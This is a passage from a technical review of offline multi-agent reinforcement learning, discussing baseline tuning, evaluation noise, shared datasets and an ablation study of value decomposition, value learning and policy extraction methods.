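Differences in the data explain part of this. Wang and colleagues trained on random subsets of the collection, and the two groups may not have used the same grades. Wang and colleagues also used a modified StarCraft environment, so their 5m_vs_6m data, for example, are incompatible with CFCQL's data for the map of the same name.

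Implementation and tuning probably matter more. OMAR's developers released code only for continuous actions, so other groups that tested it on StarCraft had to write their own discrete version. This doesn't explain the Ant failures, since actions there are continuous, but the penalty weight of 1 that Wang and colleagues used might. On the same Ant medium data, the re-evaluation's MADDPG with a penalty weight of 3 and suitable noise earned 1,395, with a standard deviation of only 15. That MADDPG also evaluated joint actions, which OMAR does not, so the weight may not be the only cause.

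Per-agent TD3+BC has a similar history. It averaged 41 across the four cooperative navigation datasets in the OMAR paper, while a closely related method in the re-evaluation averaged 114 on the same data with the default imitation weight. Kim and Sycara also improved per-agent TD3+BC by retuning it on other particle tasks, which again suggests that earlier results understated the baseline.

Training length and evaluation noise also affect comparisons between methods. On medium data for the map 8m, the QMIX version of CQL was ahead of behaviour cloning after 25,000 training steps and behind it after 50,000. Choosing the better stopping point requires evaluation scores during training, which an offline learner does not have. Evaluations usually consist of 32 battles, so a team with a true win rate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points in a single training run and 4 in an average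 of five, not counting variation between runs.

### Shared datasets

A common repository already existed when most of these comparisons appeared. *Off-the-Grid MARL* (Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues, 2023) released OG-MARL, a framework with datasets and baselines, because the field had no standard ones. *Putting Data at the Centre* later converted 88 datasets to one format, including those made for OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and AlberDICE, and recommended that researchers report the spread of returns and the share of distinct joint actions. The re-evaluation also recommended at least three or four baselines, ten training runs, a fixed training budget and no use of test scores to steer training.

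Standardising the format of datasets does not make them more demanding. The review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many datasets come from static or hand-designed policies and may under-represent situations where coordination is critical. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered existing datasets too simple and built *Hokoff* from the commercial game Honor of Kings.

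The newest shared benchmark, by Hidaoui and colleagues, tests whether a team can handle tasks it never trained on. It has 28 training sets and 34 test sets from warehouse, Connector, foraging and StarCraft-like tasks. Training on several tasks at once raised performance on unseen tasks 3.2-fold on average, whereas adding more records of the same tasks helped little. The offline learning methods outperformed imitation, though Hidaoui and colleagues still describe imitation as a surprisingly strong baseline. Their conservative method got worse on the foraging task as they added training tasks, possibly because the data contained too much expert play.

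Their scores come from the best checkpoint during training, averaged over three training runs. Finding that checkpoint requires testing in the environment, which the 2024 guidelines advise against. The benchmark is also for agents that see one another's choices, so it does not compare CFCQL, OMIGA, AlberDICE and InSPO under one tuning budget.

### Which part of the algorithm makes the difference?

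Instead of comparing whole published methods, *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, varies their parts. Lee and colleagues combined four ways of building the team's value, three ways of learning it and two ways of extracting a policy:

- *Value decomposition.* They compared a single value function over joint actions, a non-linear mixing network with their rescaling, a plain sum of individual values, and separate values for each agent.
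- *Value learning.* The next action in the target came from the current policy, or from the record (a rule called SARSA), or the method was implicit Q-learning.
- *Policy extraction.* The policy either maximised the value with an imitation penalty or imitated recorded actions with advantage weights.

They trained every combination eight times on four continuous-control tasks with four datasets each, at four regularisation strengths. Implicit Q-learning also had two expectile settings, which brings the total to 16,384 runs.

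Value decomposition and policy extraction affected performance much more than value learning did. The mixing network was the best or second best of the four kinds of decomposition in 17 of 24 configurations. If all four were equally good, it would be expected to reach the top two in about 12, so its advantage is clear but not overwhelming. All four did about equally well on the original StarCraft maps, but the mixing network did better on the more random SMACv2 maps. Adding it to OMIGA and MAC-Flow improved their results on medium data and left those on good data unchanged.

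The value-learning method had a surprisingly small effect, given how much of the theory concerns targets that contain OOD joint actions. SARSA gave similar results to the usual target, even though only the latter uses such actions. This is probably because every policy in the experiment was already regularised towards the data, which kept the next actions in the usual target near the recorded ones. The experiment left out conservative penalties on the values, so it cannot show whether those matter.

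The paper does not report how much of the performance comes from the regulariser, because both extraction methods are forms of behaviour regularisation and there is no unregularised run. The published scores are also the best over the four regularisation strengths, so they don't show how much a poor choice of strength lowers performance. Even after this selection, weighted imitation was steadier than the imitation penalty, which shows that the form of the regularisation matters. The imitation penalty was similarly unsteady in the re-evaluation's baselines, where it was excellent on Hopper expert data and close to useless on Ant medium-expert data.

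Lee and colleagues use a two-step game to argue for the mixing network. One agent first chooses between a safe state, where the team always earns 7, and a risky one. In the risky state, two agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns 8 if both choose the second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. All combinations are equally common in the data. The best additive fit to the risky state estimates its highest reward at 6.5, so the team takes the safe 7. A mixing network can represent the 8 exactly, and in the experiment the team using it learned to choose the risky state.

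The data for that game include every joint action, so it tests how well a value function can represent coordination, not how it treats unseen combinations. The mixing network still satisfies the IGM condition, so an exact fit to the XOR data with three joint actions would favour the unrecorded (B,B).
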